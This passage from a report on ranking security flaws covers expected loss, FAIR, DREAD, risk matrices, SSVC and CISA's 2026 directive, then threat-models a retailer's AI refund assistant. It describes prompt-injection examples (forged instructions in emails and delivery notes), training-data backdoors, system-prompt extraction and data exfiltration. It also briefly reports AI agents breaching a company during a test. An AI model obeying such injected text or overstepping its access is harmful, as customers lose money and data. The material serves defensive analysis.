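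The hours matter because each flaw stays open while the team fixes another. Suppose one engineer does all the work, a month has 160 working hours, and an attack is equally likely at any time. If the engineer starts with C, it stays open for 8 hours and B for 48. The expected loss is $60,000 × 8/160 for C plus $120,000 × 48/160 for B, or $39,000. Starting with B leaves it open for 40 hours and C for 48, which raises the expected loss to $48,000. A adds only a few dollars either way.

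The severity order costs about $41,250, which is less than the order by expected loss, but only because A happens to take two hours. If A took 40 hours, the severity order would cost about $84,000.

Dividing expected loss by the hours each fix takes gives the cheapest order if an engineer will work through the whole list. It can give the wrong order if the team will stop partway. If the retailer has hired a contractor for 40 hours and nobody will continue the work, the contractor should fix B, because that removes $120,000 of expected loss a month, while fixing A and C removes about $60,000.

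### From single figures to ranges

An average also doesn't show how large the losses could be in a bad month. The retailer could probably survive a loss of $400,000, but a loss of several million might put it out of business. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces single figures with ranges. The security executive Jack Jones devised the method, and the standards body The Open Group now publishes it.

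An analyst using FAIR first estimates how often attackers will act against an asset and what share of those attempts will succeed. Together these give the frequency of loss. The analyst then estimates the size of the loss, which includes direct costs of the attack, such as repairs and lost sales, and costs from how people react to it, such as fines, lawsuits and customers who leave. The analyst gives each estimate as a range, and a program draws values from the ranges thousands of times.

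For C, the team might put the monthly chance of a successful attack between 0.5% and 5%, with an average of 2%. It might be 90% sure that the loss would be between $600,000 and $8 million, with smaller losses more common than large ones. In each simulated month, the program draws a probability, uses it to decide at random whether an attack succeeds, and if so draws a loss. If the losses follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), the average loss is about $3 million, as in the table.

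In 10,000 simulated months, C causes a loss in about 200, and about 30 of those losses exceed $5 million. If the team's 90% range for B is $100,000 to $1 million, B causes a loss in about 3,000 months, but almost never one above $5 million. If a loss of that size would bankrupt the retailer, the team has a good reason to start with C even though B costs more on average.

The simulation adds no evidence about attackers, so 10,000 runs do not make the team's guesses more accurate. But the ranges help the team see which guesses affect the ranking. C overtakes B in expected loss if its monthly probability is above 4%, and falls behind B per hour of work if that probability is below 0.8%. Both values are within the team's range, so B and C could swap places in either ranking. A would stay last even if its expected loss were a hundred times larger. The team should therefore spend its research time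 on C's likelihood rather than A's figures.

### Scores and coloured grids

Many teams score threats on a simple scale to avoid writing down probabilities and dollar amounts they can't defend. DREAD, which began at Microsoft, has five factors: damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy the attack is), affected users, and discoverability (how easily someone could find the weakness). A team typically rates each factor from 0 to 10 and takes the average.

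Suppose the retailer gives B ratings of 5, 9, 8, 5 and 8, an average of 7.0. C gets 10, 7, 4, 10 and 3, an average of 6.8, so B comes first. Some practitioners object to the last rating, discoverability, because it rewards a company for hiding its weaknesses, so they always set it to 10. The averages then become 7.4 for B and 8.2 for C, which puts C first even though the flaws are the same.

The scales are arbitrary because their points have no unit. The average treats one point of damage as equal to one point of reproducibility, though nobody can say whether they are. Averaging also gives a score of 8 to a threat that nobody could carry out, if it rates 0 for exploitability and 10 for everything else. Multiplying probability by loss avoids this, because a threat with zero probability has an expected loss of zero.

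DREAD's defenders can fairly argue that the ratings make colleagues discuss the same five points, and that a team with written definitions may apply them consistently. That makes DREAD useful for starting a discussion, but a difference of 0.2 between scores shouldn't decide what the retailer fixes. Microsoft had stopped using DREAD by about 2008.

Another common tool is the *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of harm on the other. Each cell has a colour or a label, such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox proved mathematically that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

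Such a mistake is easy to produce. Suppose the retailer treats a monthly chance above 25% as high likelihood and 5% to 25% as medium, and treats a loss of $100,000 to $1 million as medium harm. B, with a 30% chance of a $400,000 loss, has high likelihood and medium harm. A fourth flaw, with a 24% chance of a $900,000 loss, is medium on both, so the matrix ranks it below B even though its expected loss is $216,000, compared with $120,000 for B.

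The mistake happens because risks with equal expected loss lie along a curve, but the cells are rectangles, so two cells with different labels can contain overlapping ranges of expected loss. Narrower bands reduce the errors but don't remove them.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss when the more likely events are the less harmful ones, as is often the case in security. Suppose likelihood and harm are each scored from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. The matrix rates a risk low if it is in the lower half of both scales, and medium if it is in the upper half of only one. Suppose also that each risk's likelihood and harm add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and harm 0.15 is medium, with a product of 0.09. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and harm 0.35 is low, with a product of 0.14. Every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, so a team that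 follows the matrix will always rank a medium risk and a low risk in the wrong order.

This set is an extreme case, and a team that knew its probabilities and losses precisely wouldn't need a matrix. Managers like matrices because they can place a risk in a band without pretending to know more. But choosing a band already means accepting a rough range, which the team could use in a calculation like the one for C instead of reducing it to a colour.

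### A decision tree instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), published in 2019 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, uses no arithmetic. A year earlier, in *Towards Improving CVSS*, several of them had found no adequate justification for the numerical weights in the CVSS formula.

The SSVC paper also rejects a single score for practical reasons. A software maker has to decide whether to write a fix, while a hospital has to decide whether to interrupt its work to install one, and the same number can't settle both decisions. Nobody can act on a score of 8.1 until somebody chooses a cut-off. With SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions in turn, and the last answer leads to an action.

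CISA uses a version with four outcomes. *Track* means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and *Track\** means doing the same while watching it more closely. *Attend* means fixing it sooner, with supervisors involved, and *Act* means fixing it as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved. The questions, as Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, lists them, concern:

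- **Exploitation:** none known, public exploit code, or active attacks
- **Automation:** whether attackers can reliably automate the attack
- **Technical impact:** partial or total control of the system
- **Mission and well-being:** low, medium or high importance to the organisation's work and the public

CISA's decision tree has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* advises that organisations whose work differs from CISA's can choose from other trees.

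A tree still contains judgements about what matters most, because somebody has to assign an action to each combination. These judgements are easier to challenge than the weights in a formula, because the retailer can change any of the 36 outcomes it thinks is wrong without affecting the others. But a tree produces many ties. A team with 200 flaws marked "Attend" still has to choose which to fix first, and could rank them by expected loss per hour.

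### Sixteen combinations and five deadlines

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal civilian agencies to use a shorter decision tree to set deadlines for fixing flaws. It replaced a simpler 2021 rule. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the old rule gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in the KEV catalog and six months to fix older ones.

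The new tree has four questions, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes. Is the affected system publicly exposed? Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it? Does the attacker gain partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from the Carnegie Mellon group behind SSVC, gives the deadline for each of the sixteen combinations:

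| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

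"Triage" here means a forensic check for signs that someone has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system.

If total control counts as a yes, the three-day class consists of the five combinations with at least three yeses. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) states this rule correctly. Tenable says every KEV flaw that gives total control has to be fixed in three days, but the table allows 14 days if the flaw is neither exposed nor automatable. Netzer's table is correct, but her summary of the three-day deadline mentions only flaws that meet all four conditions. An agency that relied on that summary would overlook the other four combinations.

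The retailer isn't bound by the directive but can use the table. Suppose B is in the KEV catalog and automatable but gives only partial control. Because the web shop is exposed to the internet, B's deadline is three days. C is on an exposed server and gives total control, but it isn't in the catalog and attackers can't automate the attack, so its deadline is 14 days. A is automatable and gives total control, but it is neither exposed nor in the catalog, so its deadline is 60 days. This order matches the ranking by expected loss, and the team didn't have to estimate any probability or dollar amount.

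With deadlines, the team can also choose what to do first. It can still begin with C if it finishes B within three days. Together, the two fixes take 48 hours of work, which two engineers could just manage in three eight-hour days.

The deadlines change with the circumstances. If someone connects the test server to the internet, A's deadline drops from 60 days to three. Taking a system off the internet usually lengthens the deadline. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, similarly allows providers to make a flaw unreachable or impossible to exploit automatically instead of repairing it fully.

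The four questions don't cover what the system is for. A payroll server and a test server with the same answers get the same deadline, even if the payroll server holds every employee's bank details. The general SSVC tree covers this with its question about mission and well-being, and Netzer recommends that agencies keep using it. Omitting that question probably makes the rule easier to apply across more than a hundred agencies, but a retailer that knows its likely losses has no reason to ignore them.

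The answers can also be hard to get. Agencies have to work out for themselves which systems are exposed. CISA publishes answers to the other three questions. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of SSVC data, found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had the necessary SSVC data when the directive came out. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. If an exposed flaw gives partial control and isn't in the catalog, this assumption cuts the deadline from 60 days to 14.

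### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

CISA tried the rule on data from one large, unnamed civilian agency. Only 1% of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day class, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Presumably the same flaw on 50 machines counts as 50 instances. If an agency had 500,000 instances, 1% would be 5,000, though one update can close many of them. The trial doesn't show whether staff could finish the urgent fixes in time.

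Evidence from other organisations is discouraging. CISA officials cite Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Three days is far shorter than normal practice, but these figures don't prove that federal agencies will fail, because they aren't specific to those agencies, which already had binding deadlines.

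Chris Butera of CISA believes agencies can meet the three-day deadline, and says CISA chose it over 24 hours for that reason. He hopes that postponing less urgent fixes will free the time. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can patch that quickly today. He also expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, which is compatible with CISA's 1% because a large share of new KEV entries could get three days while the catalog remains a small part of what an agency has to fix.

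Agencies must follow the full set of deadlines from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting three-day deadlines for new KEV entries in October. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) describes four flaws that were all given three-day deadlines. One was a critical flaw in a Cisco email product, with a CVSS score of 9.8, and another was a medium-severity flaw in backup software. A team fixing them in order of severity would have left the backup flaw until last.

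A yes-or-no question can also hide large differences in the evidence. On 26 October, CISA added two PHP flaws to the catalog, requiring a fix within three days and a forensic check. Three days earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had reported tests and failed attempts but no successful exploitation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. In the table, these flaws count the same as ones that attackers have used for months. An early warning may well justify that, but a team with ten flaws due on the same day needs a finer measure to rank them. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports that Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos, a security research group, suggests also looking at EPSS scores.

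The forensic check makes the three-day deadline even harder to meet. CISA's guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, allows two hours after a KEV listing to work out whether a check is needed. Within the first day, staff should collect evidence from the computer's memory, install the patch and begin isolating affected systems. They have to collect the evidence before patching, because restarting a computer erases its memory. They then look for signs of an intruder and produce a report by the end of the third day.

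### Flaws that are dangerous together

Ranking flaws one at a time can miss an attack that needs several of them. Suppose one flaw in the retailer's back office reveals the clerks' usernames, which are random strings, and another lets anyone who knows a username reset its password. Neither is much use alone, so a team that judges them separately would rank both near the bottom. Together they let a stranger log in as a clerk. If the chance of that is 5% a month and the loss is $3 million, the expected loss is $150,000 a month, more than B's.

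Either repair removes the whole $150,000, so once the team has made one, the other is worth almost nothing. A fixed score for each flaw cannot show this dependence, but an attack tree can, by placing both flaws as steps below the same AND node.

Securin, which sells its own risk index, makes this objection to the directive in *SSVC Just Got Teeth*. The paper describes two flaws, one in an exposed web server and one in Windows' internal login system, that agencies could put off separately even though together they would let an intruder take over the network. The table gives agencies at most 60 days to fix the exposed flaw, so they could not postpone it indefinitely, but that is still a long time to leave the first half of a working attack available.

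In a real case from late October, attackers combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff reach an organisation's network from outside. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA gave agencies until 2 November to fix one of the flaws and until 13 November to fix another. Separate deadlines can make sense, because blocking one necessary step stops the whole attack. But this works only if the attackers have no substitute for that step, and CISA's table doesn't include a question about substitutes.

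CISA acknowledges another gap in the directive, which concentrates on systems at the edge of the network because intruders who are already inside mostly use valid passwords and badly configured systems. CISA recommends other defences against these intruders, such as dividing the network into separate parts and using login methods that resist phishing. The retailer's password thief and disloyal clerk are both attackers of this kind.

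### When attackers respond to the ranking

All these methods treat likelihood as a property of the flaw. Cox challenged this in another 2008 paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. As with the attack tree, attackers can switch to another route after a repair, which makes the probabilities behind the ranking wrong.

Suppose one gang accounts for most of the 30% chance of an attack through B. The team fixes B, and the gang turns to C, raising the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 8%. The expected loss from C is now $240,000 a month. Before the repair, B and C together had an expected loss of $180,000 a month, so the repair has made the retailer worse off. The same is true whenever the chance of a successful attack through C rises above 6%.

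If the team fixes only C, the gang has no reason to leave B. Even if everyone who would have used C switches to B, raising its probability to 32%, the expected loss is $128,000. A team with time for only one repair should therefore choose C, although B has twice the expected loss in the original table. Cox recommends comparing possible sets of repairs in this way, by the loss that would remain after the attacker responds to each.

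Many attackers don't change their methods when one shop fixes a flaw, though. A gang that scans the whole internet for a particular flaw will skip a shop that has fixed it and try the next address. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to that gang's behaviour, and fixing B clearly helps. Cox's objection applies mainly to attackers who specifically want something from this retailer and have the skill to try another route, so the team needs its threat actor profiles to judge how much the objection matters.

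The objection has more force against the directive, because the table is public. A foreign intelligence service can see that agencies may leave a flaw open until the next upgrade if it is unlisted, unexposed and hard to automate. But to use such a flaw, the intruder has to get inside the network first and then work by hand, which takes more effort than attacking an exposed server. If defenders notice the attack and CISA adds the flaw to the catalog, the deadline drops to 14 days or less. A ranking by CVSS base scores lacks this correction, but the correction depends on somebody noticing the attack, and a patient intruder who works by hand is harder to notice than a program that scans the whole internet.

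## What must change in a threat model when the system contains AI?

Suppose the hypothetical retailer adds an AI assistant to its customer service. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can grant refunds of up to $200. It runs on a language model that anyone can download. The retailer keeps a copy on its own server and has trained it further on 50,000 old emails and the clerks' answers.

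The team starts by updating its data-flow diagram. The assistant is a new process, and it keeps notes on each customer's earlier complaints in a new data store, its memory. Four new data flows connect the assistant to the customers, the order database, the payment service and the memory. Under the usual STRIDE rule, the process adds 6 combinations, the data store 3 and the four flows 12, for a total of 21 on top of the 42 the team already had.

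Most of those 21 are routine, but the trust boundaries need more thought. Anyone can write to the assistant, so the flow of emails clearly needs a line across it. The order database needs one too, even though it belongs to the retailer, because customers typed some of its contents, such as the delivery notes. An attacker can place an order with an instruction in the delivery note, which the assistant will read when it looks up the order. A check that covers only emails would miss this attack. The memory also needs a line, because the assistant writes its notes from what customers tell it.

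### Instructions and data in the same text

The team can protect the boundary at the search box by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. Before each reply, the assistant's software joins the *system prompt* (the retailer's standing instructions), the email, the order record and the notes from memory into one text, which the model processes as a single sequence.

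*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems, traces many weaknesses in language-model applications to this shared channel. It compares the channel to the flaw behind SQL injection, the attack that works on the retailer's search box.

A customer might email a retailer's AI assistant to complain about a cracked teapot, and end with a line that claims to come from the retailer's head office. The line tells the assistant to refund every order this customer has placed and to include the ten most recent delivery addresses in its reply. A clerk would realise that the customer had written it. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the email only as combined text, so the forged line may affect its output as much as a real instruction would.

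The trust boundary therefore runs through the model's input. The software can mark it, for example by putting labels around the email and adding an instruction to treat everything between them as information. But these measures can't enforce the boundary, because the output still depends on every word in the input. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating the assembly of this text as a separate security boundary. For the retailer, that means listing every source of text, who can write to it and how long the text stays there.

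The team can enforce a boundary where the model's output becomes an action. If the $200 limit appears only in the system prompt, a cleverly worded email may get around it. The refund program should therefore reject any larger amount, however the email is worded. It should also cap the daily total, since an attacker could otherwise collect $8,000 by claiming $200 on each of 40 orders.

### New things to protect

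The diagram shows the assistant as a single process, which hides most of the new assets inside it. It also shows only the running system, so it leaves out the training. The team can list the assets separately and consider what would happen if someone copied or changed each one:

| Asset | If someone copies it | If someone changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The attacker can look for weaknesses in private and may recover pieces of the training emails | The assistant behaves differently for every customer |
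| Training data | Customers' names, addresses and complaints leak | The next version of the model learns the attacker's examples |
| System prompt | Fraudsters learn which complaints earn a refund | The refund rules change |
| Tool permissions | The attacker learns which tools are worth trying | The assistant can reach data or money that it shouldn't |
| Stored memory | Notes on customers leak | False notes affect later conversations |

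Microsoft adds assets that are harder to put in a diagram, such as users' trust in the system. It also advises teams to decide early what the system must never do. The retailer's first rule might be that the assistant never shows one customer another customer's order.

Some of these assets can be harmed without an attacker. The assistant might promise a refund that the retailer doesn't owe, or a clerk might approve its replies without reading them. Microsoft wants threat models to cover such accidents, which goes beyond the usual list of threat actors.

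### What each attack requires

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. Between white-box and black-box access they place grey-box access, for example when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. Applied to the retailer, the main attacks have these requirements:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
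|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Part of the training data, or the model before the retailer installs it | Where the retailer gets its data or model |
| Evasion | An input that a model has to classify | Only the model's answers, though inside knowledge makes the attack stronger |
| Direct prompt injection | Messages to the assistant | Very little |
| Indirect prompt injection | Something else that the assistant reads, such as a document | That the assistant will read it |
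| Extraction of data, prompts or weights | Messages to the assistant, with a view of its answers | Very little, though details help |
| Abuse of tools | The same as for prompt injection | Roughly what the tools can do |

In a *poisoning* attack, someone interferes with what a model learns. The clerk with the grudge could do this by granting refunds in reply to 200 emails that contain an odd phrase. When the retailer next trains the model, the model may learn to connect the phrase with refunds. This is a *backdoor*, and it normally requires control of both the training data and the later input. The clerk has both, since anyone can email the phrase. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning can work with a relatively small part of the training data. The 200 emails would be 0.4% of the original 50,000.

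The retailer could also download a model that already contains a backdoor. Further training on customer emails might not remove it, because researchers have found backdoors that survive such training and even safety training.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters the input without changing the model, as with the altered stop sign. The retailer's mail filter is a classifier, so a fraudster could send many versions of an email and keep the wording that gets a reply.

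Prompt injection is *direct* when the attacker is the system's main user, like the customer who forged a line from head office, and *indirect* when the attacker reaches the model through other content it reads. Suppose a criminal sends a customer a fake delivery notice with hidden instructions, and the customer forwards it to the retailer to ask whether it is genuine. The assistant reads the instructions even though the criminal has never contacted the retailer. If it follows them and sends the customer's address to the criminal, the victim is the user who started the conversation.

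Attackers don't need the model's weights for either kind of injection, but the weights help because some programs can use them to search for a string that pushes the model towards a chosen answer. Strings found on one model can also work on others, so an attacker can practise on a public model before trying a private one. The retailer makes this easier because its model is a public one that has been trained further. An attacker who guesses which public model it started from has grey-box access, since they know the original weights but not the changed ones.

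Extraction attacks use messages to get information out of a system. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain models and data sets. Models can also reveal private details such as email addresses, in some cases at rates above 8%, though they may match an address to the wrong person. Attackers who already know part of a text can usually extract more of it.

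Copying the weights through queries is much harder. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models this way, but other work suggests that attackers can at best build an imitation that performs about as well as the original. A thief who wanted the retailer's weights would find it easier to break into its server. Vassilev and colleagues' classification leaves such break-ins to ordinary security classifications, so a team that used it alone would miss the easiest way to steal the weights.

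Abuse of tools often starts with prompt injection, and the tools determine how much harm follows. An assistant that could only write replies might embarrass the retailer, but this one can also pay out money, and its database account lets it read every order.

### A shortcut for finding dangerous combinations

A team can spot one serious problem without going through all these attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker can put an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. The retailer's assistant has all three, since it can access the order database, reads incoming emails and replies to them. An attacker who emails it could receive the data in the reply.

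Stolen data can leave the system in ways that are hard to notice. A tool that loads an image from a web address can leak data, because the address can contain the stolen text. A link in a reply can do the same if someone clicks on it.

Removing any one of the three breaks the combination. The retailer can't stop the assistant reading emails, but it can restrict the lookup tool to the sender's own orders. An injected instruction could then reveal only data the sender already has a right to see, provided the retailer checks for forged sender addresses. The restriction has to be in the lookup tool's code, for the same reason as the refund limit.

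Willison has collected dozens of cases in which researchers used this kind of attack on commercial products, including ones from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The makers usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. These cases are good evidence that the attack works on real products, but we can't tell from them how often attempts fail. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can keep emailing the assistant has many chances to find wording that the product misses.

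The shortcut is meant for data theft, so it doesn't cover the refunds. An attacker who wants money needs only untrusted content and a tool that pays. If the retailer blocked all access to private data but left the refund tool unchanged, the assistant would pass Willison's test and could still give away $200 at a time.

### What the frameworks add

MITRE ATLAS, one of several frameworks that cover AI systems more specifically, catalogues techniques for attacking them, much as ATT&CK does for ordinary intrusions. The retailer's team could mark the techniques that would work on the assistant. But ATLAS doesn't include steps for carrying out an assessment, as *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) points out.

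OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models, with prompt injection in first place. Its separate top ten for agents includes hijacked goals, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* also mentions tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges.

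The retailer can skip the entry on communication between agents, since it has only one agent. Abuse of privileges matters more, because the assistant's account can read the whole order database. The clerk who can export the customer table creates the same weakness, except that strangers can send the assistant instructions. OWASP recommends *least agency*, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks.

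According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP based its list of ten AI agent risks on real incidents. That is a good reason to check each entry, but the list doesn't show how common each risk is.

MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides a system of agents into seven layers, from the underlying model to the agents and services around it. Analysts look for threats within each layer and then for attacks that cross several. The method suits a company with many connected agents better than a retailer with one assistant and three tools.

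STRIDE-AI redefines the six STRIDE categories for AI systems. Tampering, for instance, means poisoning data or models. Analysts map the data flows, mark what Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries", check each boundary against the six redefined categories, and draw attack trees. Mauri and Damiani had already used the name STRIDE-AI for a different method in 2021.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original six categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, *context poisoning* (planting false information in an agent's memory or working text), interference with the agent's reasoning, and unsafe use of tools. Its software reads a diagram of the system and drafts the list of threats.

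*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) extends LINDDUN, an older method with seven categories of privacy threat, to include attacks on the model itself. One such attack is *membership inference*, which means working out whether someone's data was in the training set. An attacker might learn that a particular person had once complained to the retailer about a teapot or, if a clinic had trained a model on its patients' records, that someone was a patient there.

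Most of these methods start from an outside attacker. The retailer also has to decide whether to list the assistant itself as a threat actor, given that OpenAI's agents breached another company during a test. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 specialists and officials rated possible projects for improving AI security. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the computers they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness, and rules for what agents may do ranked third for importance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

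The retailer can consider what would happen if every output from its assistant were hostile, without first estimating how likely the assistant is to misbehave unprompted. In that case, the assistant could send out any order record and grant refunds up to the daily cap. Restricting the lookup tool and lowering the cap would reduce that harm whether the cause was an attacker, an accident or the model itself.

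### Two frameworks, one assistant

STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE both extend STRIDE, but they would direct the team to different threats. The table shows which part of each framework, if any, points directly to a threat:

| Threat to the retailer | STRIDE-AI | ASTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| An email overrides the system prompt | Alignment bypass (was elevation of privilege) | Prompt injection |
| A thief writes from a forged address and asks about someone else's order | No direct match | Spoofing |
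| A false note in memory makes later refunds look justified | No direct match | Context poisoning |
| The assistant pays a refund on the wrong order | No direct match | Unsafe use of tools |
| The model reveals a customer's details from its training emails | Model inversion (was information disclosure) | Information disclosure, without mention of training data |
| Someone sends emails designed to use up computing power | Resource exhaustion (was denial of service) | Denial of service |

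The forged address is the most worrying gap. In STRIDE-AI, spoofing refers to a fake model service that collects what users type. That could affect the retailer if it rented a model from an unknown supplier, but a thief posing as a customer is a much more ordinary problem. The thief's email needs no hidden instructions, because the assistant would be doing its job for the wrong person. A team that replaced the old meanings with the new ones could easily miss this attack.

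ASTRIDE keeps the old meaning, so it would lead the team to the forged address. It also covers mistakes with tools, which matters for an assistant that hands out money. But its agent category focuses on the running system, so an analyst would have to know from another source, such as STRIDE-AI, which states it explicitly, that a model can leak its training data.

The team would therefore do best to keep STRIDE's original meanings and use the AI-specific ones as extra examples. Plain STRIDE already covers most of these threats. A database command in a delivery note and an instruction in an email can both give a stranger the system's rights, so both fit under elevation of privilege. However, plain STRIDE lacks a reminder that ordinary text can now act as a command.

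Bandara and colleagues would probably reply that a separate category prompts analysts to look for such threats, while a broad category only allows them to be included. That seems plausible, but a longer checklist can also cause analysts to miss more threats, as perhaps happened with the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study.

### Do the frameworks find more real threats?

To show that a framework improves on plain STRIDE, researchers would need to have comparable groups of analysts use each method on the same AI system, then count the real threats and false alarms from each. The STRIDE-AI, ASTRIDE and PriMod4AI papers test their methods in other ways.

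Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot much like the retailer's assistant. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, and answered questions about an invented company's products. Its input included customer emails, and using STRIDE-AI, they identified instructions hidden in those emails as a likely threat. They then wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and tried each prompt three times.

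The attacks succeeded in 80% of runs. After the researchers removed formatting code from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put labels around the emails, the success rate fell to 15%. It fell from 90% to 20% for attacks split into harmless-looking fragments, and from 75% to 10% for instructions hidden in retrieved documents. These figures seem to be rounded, since 75% of 30 runs is 22.5.

This drop measures how well the repairs worked, but it is weak evidence that STRIDE-AI finds more threats than plain STRIDE. The researchers found the threat they later tested, but they didn't count the others they found or missed, and nobody analysed the chatbot with plain STRIDE. A security engineer who had read about prompt injection would probably have suspected the emails without any framework.

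The paper's definition of success was also broad and included any reply outside the chatbot's intended role. In the main example, the chatbot announced that it had made a customer an administrator and then listed users' passwords. The paper doesn't describe a tool for changing accounts or a connection to a user database, so the model may have invented the reply. The retailer would need to know whether money had left its account.

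Both rounds used the same 50 prompts. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own defences. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz accept that their test covers a single case and that further validation is necessary.

Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 artificial examples of system diagrams with labelled threats, two thirds to train their models and the rest for validation and testing. They report how the models' error changed during training and give examples of output from before and after it. One model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools afterwards.

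This shows that the models learned to use the new category, as their training examples taught them to. The researchers conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but they give no accuracy figures and no comparison with analysts using plain STRIDE. They also report signs of overfitting, which means that a model has learned its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones. A retailer's real diagram, with its odd connections and missing labels, could be harder than the artificial ones.

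Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on a face-recognition login with seven data flows and a self-driving system with fourteen. They compared it with PILLAR, a tool that applies LINDDUN using a language model. PILLAR matched threat categories to data flows, and an analyst removed the irrelevant matches. PriMod4AI found between 77.5% and 85.2% of the remaining matches, depending on the system and the language model. It therefore mostly reproduces PILLAR's results for the older categories, but the researchers don't claim that those results are correct.

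The researchers had no list of correct answers for the new attacks on models, so they measured how well two language models agreed across old and new threats together. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for the login and 0.69 for the self-driving system, which would normally be substantial agreement. However, they treated two threats as the same if their names overlapped by more than 20%, so "Unencrypted Data Transfer" and "Data Extraction" count as one threat because they share one of four different words, or 25%.

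The kappa values are also hard to reconcile with the raw agreement reported beside them. For the login, the two models agreed on 78% of yes-or-no judgements, which allows a kappa of at most about 0.58 if all the judgements are pooled. The researchers may have averaged separate values for each data flow, but they don't explain this. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the threats were real, since both models worked from the same two collections of known threats.

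Microsoft reports no evaluation of its guidance. Its main recommendations, such as limiting what tools can do, are useful even if the team hasn't found every threat.

The test of ThreMoLIA by Adamov and colleagues is closer to a fair comparison, although it did not count false alarms. Microsoft's conventional tool did worst on the mock bank's AI customer support, which suggests that such a tool can miss much in an AI system. But ThreMoLIA runs on a language model, so its advantage may have little to do with AI-specific categories.

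The retailer could try an extra checklist in perhaps an afternoon, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. A company planning to replace its existing method, or to buy software that drafts its threat models, would have reason to ask for a direct comparison first.

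## Can weaknesses in AI systems be ranked by likelihood and harm?

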